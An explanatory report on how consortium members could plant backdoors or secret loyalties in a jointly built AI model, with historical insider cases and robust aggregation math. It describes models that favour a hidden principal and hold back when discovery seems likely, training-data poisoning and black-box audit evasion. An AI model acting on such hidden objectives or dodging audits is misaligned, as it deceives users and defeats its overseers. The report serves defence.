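# Protecting jointly built AI models from a defecting member

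## What is joint AI development, and what could a defecting member do to it?

In joint AI development, several organisations, which may be companies, research laboratories or states, build a single AI model together. Each partner contributes something the others lack or cannot afford alone, such as data, computing power, engineers or money, and each gets to use a model it could not have built by itself. To work together, the partners have to give one another access to the model while they build it. A defecting member could use that access to make the model serve its own ends while appearing to follow the rules. Participants in some earlier technical collaborations used their access in this way.

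Such a participant is a defecting member. It may be a whole organisation, one employee, or an AI system that does engineering work inside a member firm. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on tampering with advanced AI systems, list insiders and misaligned AI agents as threats alongside hostile states and terrorist groups. The member defects from the agreed specification, a written statement of how the joint model should behave, which all members have accepted. Without that document, nobody could tell whether a member had broken an agreement or only failed to do what the others hoped.

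### How a large model is made

A large language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. It takes in text, split into words and word fragments called tokens, and predicts the next token. Engineers train the model rather than writing its behaviour by hand. They start with random weights and run a program that gives the model a passage, measures how badly it predicted each next token (the loss), and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. The program repeats this for weeks or months. For example, the open research project Marin began a run in August 2026 with 535 billion weights, 18 trillion tokens and a planned duration of about three months (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*).

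That long stage is called pretraining. It produces a model that contains a lot of knowledge but only continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns this model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks. Developers first train it on examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They then set it tasks, score its attempts and strengthen whatever scored well, which is called reinforcement learning. The score is called the reward, and either a program or a second model can assign it. During evaluation, the next stage, testers measure what the model can do and whether it behaves as intended. Deployment follows, when people and other programs start to use the model. The whole sequence, from collecting the data to deployment, is called the training pipeline.

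A training stage that uses relatively little data can still have a large influence on the finished model. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model over the internet, using about 1.1 trillion tokens for pretraining and 14.8 billion, a little over one per cent as many, for fine-tuning. Yet the fine-tuning made the model competitive with other chat models. A partner who supplies a small share of the total data at the right stage can therefore shape a good deal of what users see.

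Finished weights are also very hard to interpret. A reviewer of ordinary software can look for the altered line, but Banerjee and Aarne point out that poisoned training data becomes part of what the model has learned and leaves no obvious trace in the final system.

Several organisations can share the work of building a model. One can collect the text, another can filter it, and others can lend the machines, write the rewards or run the tests. Somebody ends up holding the file that contains the final weights, and they can keep training the model after everyone else has stopped checking it.

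### Three ways of building together

Partners can pool their contributions to a model that one or two of them train in one place. On 16 March 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) announced the Nemotron Coalition, a group of AI companies that share research, data and computing to produce open models, whose weights anyone may download. NVIDIA and the French developer Mistral AI were to build the first base model together on NVIDIA's DGX Cloud. The other founding members were to help mainly with post-training and later development. Black Forest Labs brings skill with images and video. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, contributes performance requirements and evaluation datasets from real use, and LangChain contributes experience with agents that use tools over long tasks. Sarvam works on language coverage and Thinking Machines Lab works on data. Perplexity and Reflection AI contribute experience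 in building models.

By June the coalition had grown to include Naver, H Company, Nous Research and Prime Intellect. Prime Intellect (2026) contributes more than 2,500 reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with a way of scoring the model's attempts. More than 400 contributors have worked on them, so the coalition takes in material from people who may have no tie to any member. The newest partners are cybersecurity firms. *英伟达发布 Nemotron 4 Super 开源模型* (杨, 2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, names ReversingLabs and Veracode.

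The coalition has not yet released Nemotron 4, the model family for which NVIDIA founded it. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026), a Reuters story from August, described the family as still in development. On 1 December, NVIDIA said the first model in the family, Nemotron 4 Super, would come out in early 2027. Nemotron 3 Ultra, which NVIDIA had announced alongside coalition partners by June, belongs to the previous generation.

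Seven European states (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) and the European Commission have chosen a shared public laboratory instead. In Paris on 2 December 2026 they launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research lab committed to open science. The French presidency's press release, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), puts the starting budget at more than €1 billion. Private founders, including Schwarz Digits and the chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years. The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million GPU hours a year on public computers for five years (GPUs are the processors on which developers train models). That is about 11,400 GPUs running day and night. For comparison, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the largest AI data centres of the time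 at the equivalent of about 300,000 NVIDIA H100 chips.

EFAI is more modest than the "Intelsat for AGI" that some writers propose, a consortium of states that would build the most advanced AI together. It is also still mostly a plan. Its legal body needs approval, which the Commission has promised to speed up, and it is expected to start operating in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Its founders therefore have some months in which safeguards would be easy to write into the rules.

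A project can also leave the machines with their owners and spread the training itself across them. Covenant-72B, with 72 billion weights, is the largest substantial run of this kind to date. Each participant, or peer, begins a round with the same copy of the weights, θ. It trains that copy for 30 steps on its own portion of the data and arrives at slightly different weights, θᵢ. The difference, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ, is its update: the change to the model's weights that one participant computes from its own data and sends off for combination with the others'. With n updates in the round, every peer moves to the new shared weights

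θ′ = θ − α × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

where α sets the size of the step. (It was 1 for most of the run.) The peers compress their updates more than 146-fold, because ordinary internet links could not otherwise carry them quickly enough.

Anyone with the right hardware could join Lidin and colleagues' system, so a validator tests a sample of the updates in each round by applying them and checking whether the loss falls. A peer gets a negative score if its update lowers the loss more on random data than on the data assigned to it, since this suggests that it copied someone else's work or skipped its own. The system also rescales each update relative to the median size, so that no peer can dominate the average by sending a very large one.

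About 20 distinct peers took part, each with eight NVIDIA B200 chips, according to Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026). That is a small number for an open project, and the cost of joining explains it. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, says that such a peer costs roughly $50 an hour and that almost no one can join at that price.

Cruz's own project also has a claim to the record with Orion-100B, a model of 100 billion weights split into 16 pieces on separate machines. But the run was a two-day test on 48 GPUs that stopped after 1.1 billion tokens and did not yet admit untrusted contributors. Covenant-72B took about 700 times as much computation, by the usual rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Other open efforts have produced much smaller models. Pluralis trained one of 7.5 billion weights on more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs, and Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* came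 out of a public competition in summer 2026 on the same network that hosted Covenant-72B.

All of these are small compared with the leading companies' models. Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computation than training the largest models. The computation used in such runs was growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, but Epoch AI doubted that they would catch up this decade. For the next few years, a jointly built frontier model is therefore more likely to be trained in a few large data centres, whose operators will have more power over it than any peer has over Covenant-72B.

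### What counts as defection

A planted objective is a goal or behaviour that someone deliberately trains into a model, contrary to the agreed specification and hidden from the other members.

Open disagreement does not count as defection. A member may want the joint model to favour its language, its legal system or even its products, and may argue for this at every meeting. That is bargaining, and the other members can vote it down. The member defects when it loses the vote and trains the preference into the model anyway. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, makes the same distinction. Governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with a loyalty that a developer has written into a public document, but a secret loyalty is meant to escape them.

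Honest errors also fall outside the definition, but they are harder for outsiders to distinguish from deliberate changes. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended. A deliberately planted loyalty to Musk might have looked much the same in those conversations, and a defecting member who is caught will presumably claim error too. To settle such a case, the other members would need to know who changed what during training, which they cannot learn from the model's answers alone.

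Sabotage is deliberate and hidden, like a planted objective, but it has a different aim. Banerjee and Aarne use the word only for attacks that degrade a model, for example by making it less intelligent or making it waste computing power. They contrast it with subversion, in which the model itself comes to advance the attacker's interests. Performance monitoring and capability tests reveal sabotage fairly readily, but a planted objective need not lower any score, because the member who plants it wants the joint model to be good and wants as many people as possible to rely on it.

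Banerjee and Aarne worry least about subversion that gives a model a general political slant, since ordinary testing can find it, while backdoors and secret loyalties are harder to detect.

### Backdoors and secret loyalties

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the input. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that writes sound programs for most customers but inserts exploitable bugs when it detects signs of an American software environment. A tester who does not know the trigger may never see the behaviour, however many tests they run.

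A secret loyalty is a planted objective that makes a model advance the interests of one particular actor without this being disclosed. The actor, or principal, might be a state, a company or a single executive. The research agenda in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* distinguishes such loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is how widely the loyalty applies, from a single password to every conversation the model has. Action-space breadth is how freely the model chooses what to do about it, from one prescribed act to whatever it judges would help the principal. The combinations look like this:

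| | The action is fixed in advance | The model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| Active only on a narrow trigger | On a certain password, the model inserts one particular flaw into a program | On the password, the model looks for whatever would help the principal in the task at hand |
| Active everywhere | In every product comparison, the model ranks the principal's goods a little higher | The model weighs every task for chances to help the principal, and holds back when discovery seems likely |

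Everything in the upper row is also a backdoor. The lower right corner alarms researchers most because it has no fixed trigger that a tester might find by chance and no fixed harmful behavior to search for.

Researchers have built at least part of what the table describes. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first research models with secret loyalties, which were narrow and tested at three model sizes. Auditors who could only question the models seldom found the loyalty, and did better, though still poorly, once they knew whom the models were loyal to. But monitoring the training data reliably identified the poisoned examples.

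It is not known whether present methods can produce the broad sort, and researchers disagree about how hard it would be. Some think a little training would be enough, because a large model already has information about the major governments and companies and what they want, and would only need to be made to serve one of them. Others think that training a model to pursue a principal's interests steadily across unfamiliar situations would take far more data, which would give defenders more to find.

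According to the position paper, defenders have one advantage in any case. A model's loyalty has to be to somebody, so testers can list the likely principals and check whether the model favours any of them. In a joint project, that list starts with the members. It also has to include outsiders, since a member may be working for one, but a consortium of eight still has a better idea of where to look than a company that has to suspect everyone.

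### Five levels of access

What a defecting member can do depends on what it can access. The five access levels below are this report's own scale, not an industry standard.

1. The member supplies data and touches nothing else. An example is a company that sends a coalition worked examples for post-training. This can already be enough for a simple backdoor: Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by researchers at the AI company Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents sufficed, in models of between 600 million and 13 billion weights.

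2. The member computes updates, as each peer did for Covenant-72B. The training happens on its own machines, and the others receive only the resulting numbers. They can test what those numbers do to the model, but they did not watch the member produce them.

3. The member runs one stage of the pipeline, such as filtering, reward or evaluation. Whoever writes the scoring for a reinforcement-learning task decides what the model learns to treat as success. Whoever runs the evaluation knows beforehand what the tests will leave out.

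4. The member operates the shared machines or holds the final weights. NVIDIA is in this position in its own coalition, simply because the training takes place on its cloud. A national computing centre that ran EFAI's training jobs would be in it too. Such a member could change data, code or weights as they pass through its hands, including after the last test.

5. The member acts with an accomplice or has captured a checker. A peer in a distributed run who also controlled the validator would be at this level, and so would a data supplier with a friend on the evaluation team.

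The first four levels are ordered roughly from least to most reach. The fifth covers members working together and can combine with any of the others. A member's level depends on what it can access or change in practice, regardless of its contractual role. A firm that officially supplies only data, but whose engineers have administrator accounts on the training cluster, is at level 4. Similarly, a firm that supplies a reinforcement-learning environment is at level 3 because the environment includes its own scoring, even though it arrives as a file like any other dataset.

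### The safeguards

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers secure their infrastructure, audit their training data, audit the finished model and monitor it in use. They consider all four practices badly underdeveloped. Much of their advice is about how a developer can protect its own systems from intruders and disloyal staff. In a joint project, the intruder could be a partner with a legitimate account and a seat on the board, so the safeguards have to apply to the members themselves.

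Robust aggregation combines participants' updates in a way that limits how much a minority of bad updates can change the result. Separation of duties divides a process so that no single party carries out every step needed to make a harmful change. A two-person rule requires at least two authorised parties to approve or perform a sensitive action. A threshold scheme can enforce this cryptographically by requiring at least t of n parties to unlock or sign something. Verification of training checks that the model came from the agreed data, code and settings. It uses a provenance record, which is a tamper-evident log of what went into the model and who supplied or approved it. In independent evaluation, testers whom no member controls examine the model, either through its inputs and outputs alone (black-box testing) or with access to its weights and internal workings as well (white-box testing).

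## Has a participant in a joint technical project ever done this?

Yes. In the closest precedent, two US government agencies wrote a cryptographic standard together in the early 2000s, and one of them almost certainly built in a secret way to break it. Something similar happened with a maker of cipher machines and with a widely used piece of free software. Insiders at two AI companies tampered with model training and with a chatbot's instructions. No public case involves a partner training a hidden objective into a jointly built model, so much of the evidence comes from older technologies, where people also had to rely on parts they could not easily inspect.

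### Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard with a hidden key

Encryption software makes its secret keys from random numbers. Computers have little true randomness, so an algorithm called a pseudorandom number generator stretches a small random input into a long stream of numbers. Anyone who can predict the stream can work out the keys and read the messages.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian US agency, publishes generators that it considers safe. Its standards bind only federal agencies, but companies in many countries also adopt them (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022, *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*). NIST wrote its standard on generators with the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones. Each agency contributed two of the standard's four generators, and Dual_EC_DRBG was one of the NSA's.

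NSA supplied the two fixed points, P and Q, that the Dual_EC generator uses. They lie on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object whose points can be added together. If someone picks the two points at random, nobody can feasibly compute how they are related. But someone who makes one point from the other knows a secret number that links them, and can use it to predict the generator's future output from a short piece of its public output.

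In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer editing the standard, asked Don Johnson of the security company Entrust where Q came from. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reprints the reply. Johnson said that Q was in essence the public half of a random private key. He added that the committee could have generated Q openly instead, but NSA had "kyboshed" that idea and he was not allowed to discuss it in public. Kelsey wrote ten years later that he had not understood why this mattered.

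In 2005 the drafting committee was told explicitly that a backdoor was possible. NSA replied that it had generated the points in a secure, classified way and wanted existing devices that used them to remain eligible for certification. NIST compromised by adding an appendix on how users could generate their own points, but it advised them not to and kept a rule that only products using NSA's points could be certified.

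Outside researchers found another fault in the spring of 2006. Kristian Gjøsteen in Norway, and then Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko in the Netherlands, showed that the numbers were measurably biased, which should disqualify any such generator. The obvious repair was to discard more of each output. It emerged only later that this would also have closed the backdoor. NSA maintained the repair was unnecessary, and NIST published the standard in June 2006 without fixing the bias.

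By then, Dual_EC was already in an international standard. In 2003, 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved a draft by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that did not include Dual_EC. The United States was the only country to object to the whole document, and it attached a 153-page replacement that included Dual_EC. ISO issued a standard with the algorithm in 2005.

Two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, gave the public warning in a short conference talk in August 2007. *On the Possibility of a Back Door* pointed out that the standard did not state how Q was derived, and that a number linking the two points had to exist. It did not show that anyone knew the number. Schneier (2007) brought the problem to a wider audience that November in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* NIST replied that it had no evidence of anyone holding the secret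 number, and left the algorithm in place.

Cryptographers then largely forgot about Dual_EC because they assumed nobody would choose a generator so slow and suspect. But more than 50 certified cryptographic modules included it, and the security company RSA had made it the default in its BSAFE software library. Reuters reported in December 2013 that NSA had paid RSA $10 million to do so.

The matter had already become public on 5 September 2013, when the *New York Times*, *ProPublica* and the *Guardian* published documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden describing a programme to put weaknesses into commercial encryption. Within days, NIST advised against using Dual_EC. NIST (2014) removed it from the draft guidance in April 2014, and the final revision appeared on 24 June 2015, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*.

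The secret number has never surfaced, so some doubt about NSA's intent remains. Richard George, a former technical director at the agency, said in 2014 that NSA had wanted the generator for its own use and had expected nobody else to pick it. This innocent explanation looks weak. Bernstein and his co-authors note that NSA has never publicly explained the certification rule, the instruction to Johnson or the payment to RSA. When another NSA official, Michael Wertheimer, defended the agency in a mathematics journal, a group of researchers replied in a letter to Notices of the AMS (2015) that he had never directly denied the backdoor.

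NSA formally had level 1 access, because it supplied a component and two constants, but in practice it was at level 5. NIST had no elliptic-curve specialist on its staff at the time, so it relied on NSA to assess NSA's own contribution. In his notes on one draft, Kelsey pleaded for someone from NSA to check a passage that was beyond his competence. In an outside review that NIST (2014) published, the computer scientist Edward Felten concluded that NIST had acted in good faith but had failed to use its own judgement. NIST had asked itself whether it believed there was a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether the design allowed one.

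Felten also described an easy remedy. NIST could have held a public ceremony to choose new points using a verifiably random procedure already in its standard, so nobody would have had to judge whether NSA was honest.

### Crypto AG and its owners

Over several decades, governments of more than 120 countries bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland, to keep their messages secret. Miller (2020) revealed in the *Washington Post* article *‘The intelligence coup of the century’* that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned the firm. The investigation, conducted jointly with the German broadcaster ZDF, drew on a classified CIA history. A Swiss parliamentary committee, the GPDel, later obtained the same document. In its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the committee accepts the CIA history as authentic, although some of the document's details about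 Switzerland are wrong.

*For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, the Daily Herald's reprint of the investigation, describes how the scheme grew in stages. In 1951 the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed with the American cryptologist William Friedman to sell his best machines only to countries that Washington approved. By 1967 the NSA was designing the inner workings of a new electronic model. In 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, bought the company for about $5.75 million, and a law firm in Liechtenstein hid their names. Only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's role.

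From then on the owners decided who received working encryption. The company made at least two versions of each product, a secure one for friendly governments and a weakened one for everyone else. The weakened machines' output looked random, so buyers who checked nothing else had little reason to complain. At times in the 1980s, roughly 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that NSA decoded had been encrypted on Crypto AG's machines.

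Crypto AG's customers were buyers rather than partners, so the case is a looser fit than Dual_EC. It is relevant because a supplier with level 4 access, which controlled both the design and the finished product, kept up the deception for half a century. The main safeguard was the company's reputation. People trusted a Swiss company because Switzerland was neutral, and most of the company's own employees trusted it too. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman who did not know that his machines were rigged, and the publicity led the Swiss federal police to investigate. They closed the case without establishing who owned the firm.

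Switzerland's foreign intelligence service could have told them, because it had known since autumn 1993 that foreign agencies owned Crypto AG and that the company exported devices with weak encryption. The service kept this from ministers and began to gather the technical details it needed to read the messages itself, later with American consent. This arrangement brought the owners to level 5, because an authority that might have exposed them now benefited from their secret. The Germans left the partnership in 1993, and the CIA carried on until 2018.

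Some governments avoided the weak devices. The Soviet Union and China suspected that the company had ties to the West and never bought from it. The Swiss authorities did buy its devices, but they could examine them and even influence their design. The parliamentary committee assumes that they never received a weak one.

### XZ Utils and a helpful volunteer

XZ Utils is a set of free programs for compressing files, and nearly every Linux system includes it. For years a single unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him small, useful improvements. The following spring, accounts with no history in the project complained on its mailing list that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share control. Collin, who had mentioned his health problems on the list, gradually handed over more of the work. By March 2023 Jia Tan was publishing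 releases.

Jia Tan rose from level 1 to level 4 in about a year and a half, then did ordinary maintenance for almost another year. Version 5.6.0, released in February 2024, contained a backdoor that would have let the holder of a particular secret key run commands on other people's servers through SSH, the program that administrators use to log in remotely.

Open-source projects rely on the fact that anyone can read the code. Here that safeguard covered the wrong object. Jia Tan had disguised the harmful part as test data, and the instruction that activated it appeared only in the packaged release, not in the public repository where people read the code. Few people compared the two. (Reproducible builds, which let outsiders rebuild a program from its source and check that it matches, address this gap.)

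Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, found the backdoor while measuring something else. SSH logins on his test machine were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should have. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March 2024. The bad versions had reached test editions of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable editions that most servers run.

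Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. It is also unclear whether the accounts that pressed Collin belonged to the same person or to accomplices. If they belonged to accomplices, this case would also be at level 5.

### The intern at ByteDance

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed that an intern had deliberately interfered with model training in one of its research projects. The company had dismissed him in August and informed his university. Rumours on Chinese social media claimed that the incident involved more than 8,000 GPUs and caused losses above $10 million. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated and said that its commercial models were not affected. It sued him that November for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

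An intern who can disrupt other people's training jobs has at least part of what level 4 describes, despite ranking low in the company. Chinese press reports said he acted out of resentment over how the team had divided its computing power. If so, a consortium member could have the same motive, because members will be competing for the same machines.

ByteDance did not explain in its statement which safeguard should have stopped him or how it identified him, so the case offers little guidance on either point. It does show that an insider has deliberately interfered with model training, although this was sabotage, which is easier to notice than a planted objective.

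### Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including some about baseball. Users noticed within hours. The next day, xAI announced that someone had altered Grok's system prompt without authorisation early on 14 May. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company places before every conversation, and editing it can change a chatbot's behaviour without new training. The altered prompt instructed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic.

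The change came after the model had passed whatever tests xAI had set, which is typical of level 4 access. xAI already required review of changes to the prompt, but said the person had bypassed it. The company promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, add checks to prevent employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

An employee had made a similar edit in February, telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation. So xAI had some warning that one employee could change what Grok told the public.

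In July, users discovered that Grok 4 was looking up Musk's views. This was harder to explain than the May incident, which could be traced to a specific sentence with a recorded time. The programmer Simon Willison read the model's system prompt and found no instruction to consult Musk. xAI said that when someone asked for the model's opinion, it reasoned that an AI has none, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. xAI changed the prompt to tell the model not to do this.

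This explanation is plausible, and Willison also thought the behaviour was probably unintended. But the absence of an instruction in the prompt does not rule out deliberate training. Even in May, when the edit was obvious, xAI did not say who had made it or why. Outsiders could establish that someone had broken a rule, but had to rely on the company's account for the rest.

### Why the safeguards failed

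| Case | Defector's access level | Time from the first harmful step to public exposure | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual_EC_DRBG | 1 on paper, 5 in practice | About 8 years from the ISO standard | A leaker, after researchers had warned of the possibility |
| Crypto AG | 4, later 5 | About 53 years from the first machine that NSA designed | Journalists with a leaked history |
| XZ Utils | 4, possibly 5 | Five weeks from the release | An engineer on another project |
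| ByteDance | 4, in part | At least two months | Social media, then the company |
| Grok, May 2025 | 4 | Hours | Users |

In the cases that depended on trust, the defector had usually earned it with real work. Jia Tan fixed bugs for more than two years. NSA had a longer and better record. Felten mentions that it had earlier suggested changes that strengthened two important cryptographic algorithms. That gave NIST good reasons to listen to NSA, but no information about where Q came from. A consortium that vets its members carefully at the start will have the same difficulty, because a member can contribute honestly for years before defecting.

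The defectors most needed a step that nobody else repeated. NSA generated two points in secret, Jia Tan packaged the releases, and Crypto AG's owners controlled a design that ordinary customers could not see. In each case other people examined something related and found no problem. Repeating the steps would have taken little work. NIST could have generated new points itself, and any volunteer could have compared XZ's package with its source, but nobody was responsible for doing so.

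Warnings did not help much, because the people who gave them had no power to act on them. Shumow and Ferguson gave a talk, and Gjøsteen sent NIST a paper. NIST could have removed Dual_EC, but it asked for evidence that someone held the secret number, which is nearly impossible for outsiders to provide. A rule requiring contributors to show how they produced a component, or have it rejected, would have put the burden of proof on NSA.

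Committees can make this worse because, as Felten observes, standards groups work by compromise and will often accept a proposal from one determined member if it seems harmless. NIST then took too much of the committee's text for granted when it wrote its own standard. Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, adds that the editors had discounted outside criticism, and he describes the affair as an insider attack on a standards body. NIST has since changed its procedures, for instance by naming NSA staff as authors when they write part of a standard. Kelsey doubted that new procedures would be enough to prevent a repeat and put more faith in independent expertise and in colleagues who accept that such attacks happen.

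Four of the five cases came to light without any check designed to catch them. ByteDance may be the exception. Freund found the backdoor in XZ Utils while investigating a half-second delay, Snowden and the unknown source of the CIA history broke secrecy rules, and Grok's users noticed the edit to its prompt by reading its answers. The XZ Utils backdoor and the Grok edit both had visible side effects. A partner who plants an objective in a joint model has good reason to avoid side effects, and can test for them before handing over its work.

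### The cases nobody found

All five cases are known because something went wrong for the defector. Banerjee, writing about the few public examples of states sabotaging one another's technology, suggests that the most successful operations never become public. Victims do not like to admit that someone compromised their systems, and attackers have no reason to publicize what they did. The times in the table therefore probably understate how long such schemes last, since they leave out every scheme that is still running.

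The bias also works in the other direction, because there would usually be no scandal to document if a review rule deterred a would-be defector or a colleague quietly rejected a suspicious contribution. The five cases therefore cannot show how often partners defect or what share of attempts the usual safeguards stop. They show only that certain safeguards can fail and how those safeguards failed.

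They are also a poor guide to AI models. The closest thing to a real backdoor in a released model came from someone outside the companies. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, that this text ended up in the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and that users could then exploit it to get past the model's safety rules. Pliny had no more than level 1 access and no help from a partner, and announced the result. A consortium member with the same access would have the advantage of being asked for its data by the other members, and would presumably keep quiet.

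## Can honest members outvote a corrupted contribution during training?

Unlike the defectors in the earlier cases, members who compute updates for the same model do nearly the same job at the same time. Whoever combines the updates can therefore compare them and limit the effect of any outlier, which is called robust aggregation. It works well against a member who sends extreme updates to wreck the model, provided that fewer than half of the members are corrupt, the honest members have similar data, and whoever combines the updates is trustworthy.

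Robust aggregation is mainly a defence against a member at access level 2, who computes updates on its own machines. NVIDIA's coalition trains its base model on one company's cloud, so there are no separate member updates to compare. The operator of a shared data centre could compute a separate update from each supplier's data and combine these updates with a robust rule. This would also give some protection against members at level 1.

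### Why a plain average fails

Suppose five members train a model that has a single weight. Four are honest, and in one round they send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, which differ a little because each member trained on different examples. The fifth member is corrupt and sends −50. The honest members' average is 1.075, but the average of all five updates is −9.14, so the shared weight moves a long way in the wrong direction.

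A corrupt member who knows the honest updates can also choose the average. The honest updates add up to 4.3, so sending 5U − 4.3 makes the average equal any number U. Sending 5.7, for instance, makes it 2. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that the same is true for updates with any number of weights, and for any weighted average in which every participant has a nonzero share. *Power to the Clients* (Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri, 2025) showed that if the server simply adds up the updates, one participant can override the rest without seeing their updates.

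Covenant-72B's system limits the size of updates, which helps. In the example, if the server shrank the −50 update to the median size, it would become −1.1 and the average would rise from −9.14 to 0.64. The corrupt member would still cancel about 40 per cent of the honest movement, and it could do so in every round.

### The Byzantine fault model

Researchers in this field use the Byzantine fault model, named after a 1982 puzzle by Leslie Lamport and two colleagues in which generals must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. The model assumes that up to f of the n participants may send anything at all, so researchers don't have to predict what a corrupt participant will do. The rest follow the rules, but nobody knows beforehand who they are. Blanchard and colleagues also assume that the corrupt participants know the rule for combining updates, can see everyone else's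 updates and can work together. A participant whose machine crashes or whose software has a bug counts towards f too.

No rule can work under this model once half or more of the members may be corrupt (f ≥ n/2). Suppose that three of six members send 0, the other three send 1, and three of the six may be corrupt. The right answer is 0 if the first three are honest and 1 if the other three are. The six numbers are the same in both cases, so any fixed rule gives the same output and must be wrong in at least one.

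### Four rules that resist outliers

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the n proposed changes to each weight and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if n is even. To compute the trimmed mean, the server drops the f largest and f smallest changes to each weight and averages the remaining n − 2f.

If each update is a point in a space with one dimension per model weight, the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all n updates. No formula gives this point directly, so programs approximate it in repeated steps. The plain average instead minimises the total *squared* distance, which gives distant updates much more influence.

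Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, returns one member's update unchanged. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then selects the update with the lowest total. Counting only near neighbours guards against collusion. If the server chose the update closest to all the others, one corrupt member could pull the centre of the group away while a second submitted an update at the new centre and had it selected.

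To withstand f corrupt members, Krum needs a group of more than 2f + 2, so a group must have at least five members to withstand one corrupt member. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a small change to the scoring that lets Krum tolerate any number of corrupt members below half the group.

In the example, the sorted updates are −50, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3. The median is 1.0. The trimmed mean drops −50 and 1.3 and averages the other three, which also gives 1.0. With only one weight, the geometric median is the same as the ordinary median. For Krum, n − f − 2 is 2, and the scores are:

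| Update | Two nearest others | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 0.9 (1.3 is equally near) | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 1.3 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 |
| −50 | 0.9 and 1.0 | 2,590.81 + 2,601 = 5,191.81 |

Krum therefore also returns 1.0. The result would be the same if the corrupt member had sent −5,000,000. But none of the four rules returns the honest members' average of 1.075, because guarding against the −50 also means losing some honest information, here mostly the 1.3.

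### How close a rule gets to the honest average

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, proposed what has become the usual measure of this loss. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for every possible set of n updates and every group S of n − f members,

‖F(Δ₁, …, Δₙ) − m‖² ≤ κ × v

On the left, F(Δ₁, …, Δₙ) is the output of the rule, and m is the plain average of the updates from the members in S. The double bars stand for length, so the left side is the squared distance between the two. On the right, v is the variance within S, which is the average squared distance of its members' updates from m. κ (kappa) is the rule's robustness coefficient, and smaller is better. The permitted error grows with v because a corrupt update is harder to distinguish from honest ones when the honest ones differ more. If all the honest members send the same update, v is zero and the rule has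 to return exactly that update.

If S is the four honest members, m is 1.075 and v is about 0.0219. The output 1.0 has a squared error of about 0.0056, or 0.26 times v. But the inequality has to hold for every group of four, because whoever applies the rule cannot tell which four are honest. If the member who sent 1.3 were the liar and −50 were an honest update, m would be −11.75, and the squared error would be almost exactly a third of v.

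Allouah and colleagues proved that no rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 1/3 for five members with one corrupt. To see why, suppose four members send 0 and one sends 1. If the four zeros are honest, the variance v is zero and the rule must return 0. But if one of the zeros is the corrupt update, the honest updates are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with an average of 1/4 and a variance of 3/16. The output 0 then has a squared error of 1/16, a third of the variance.

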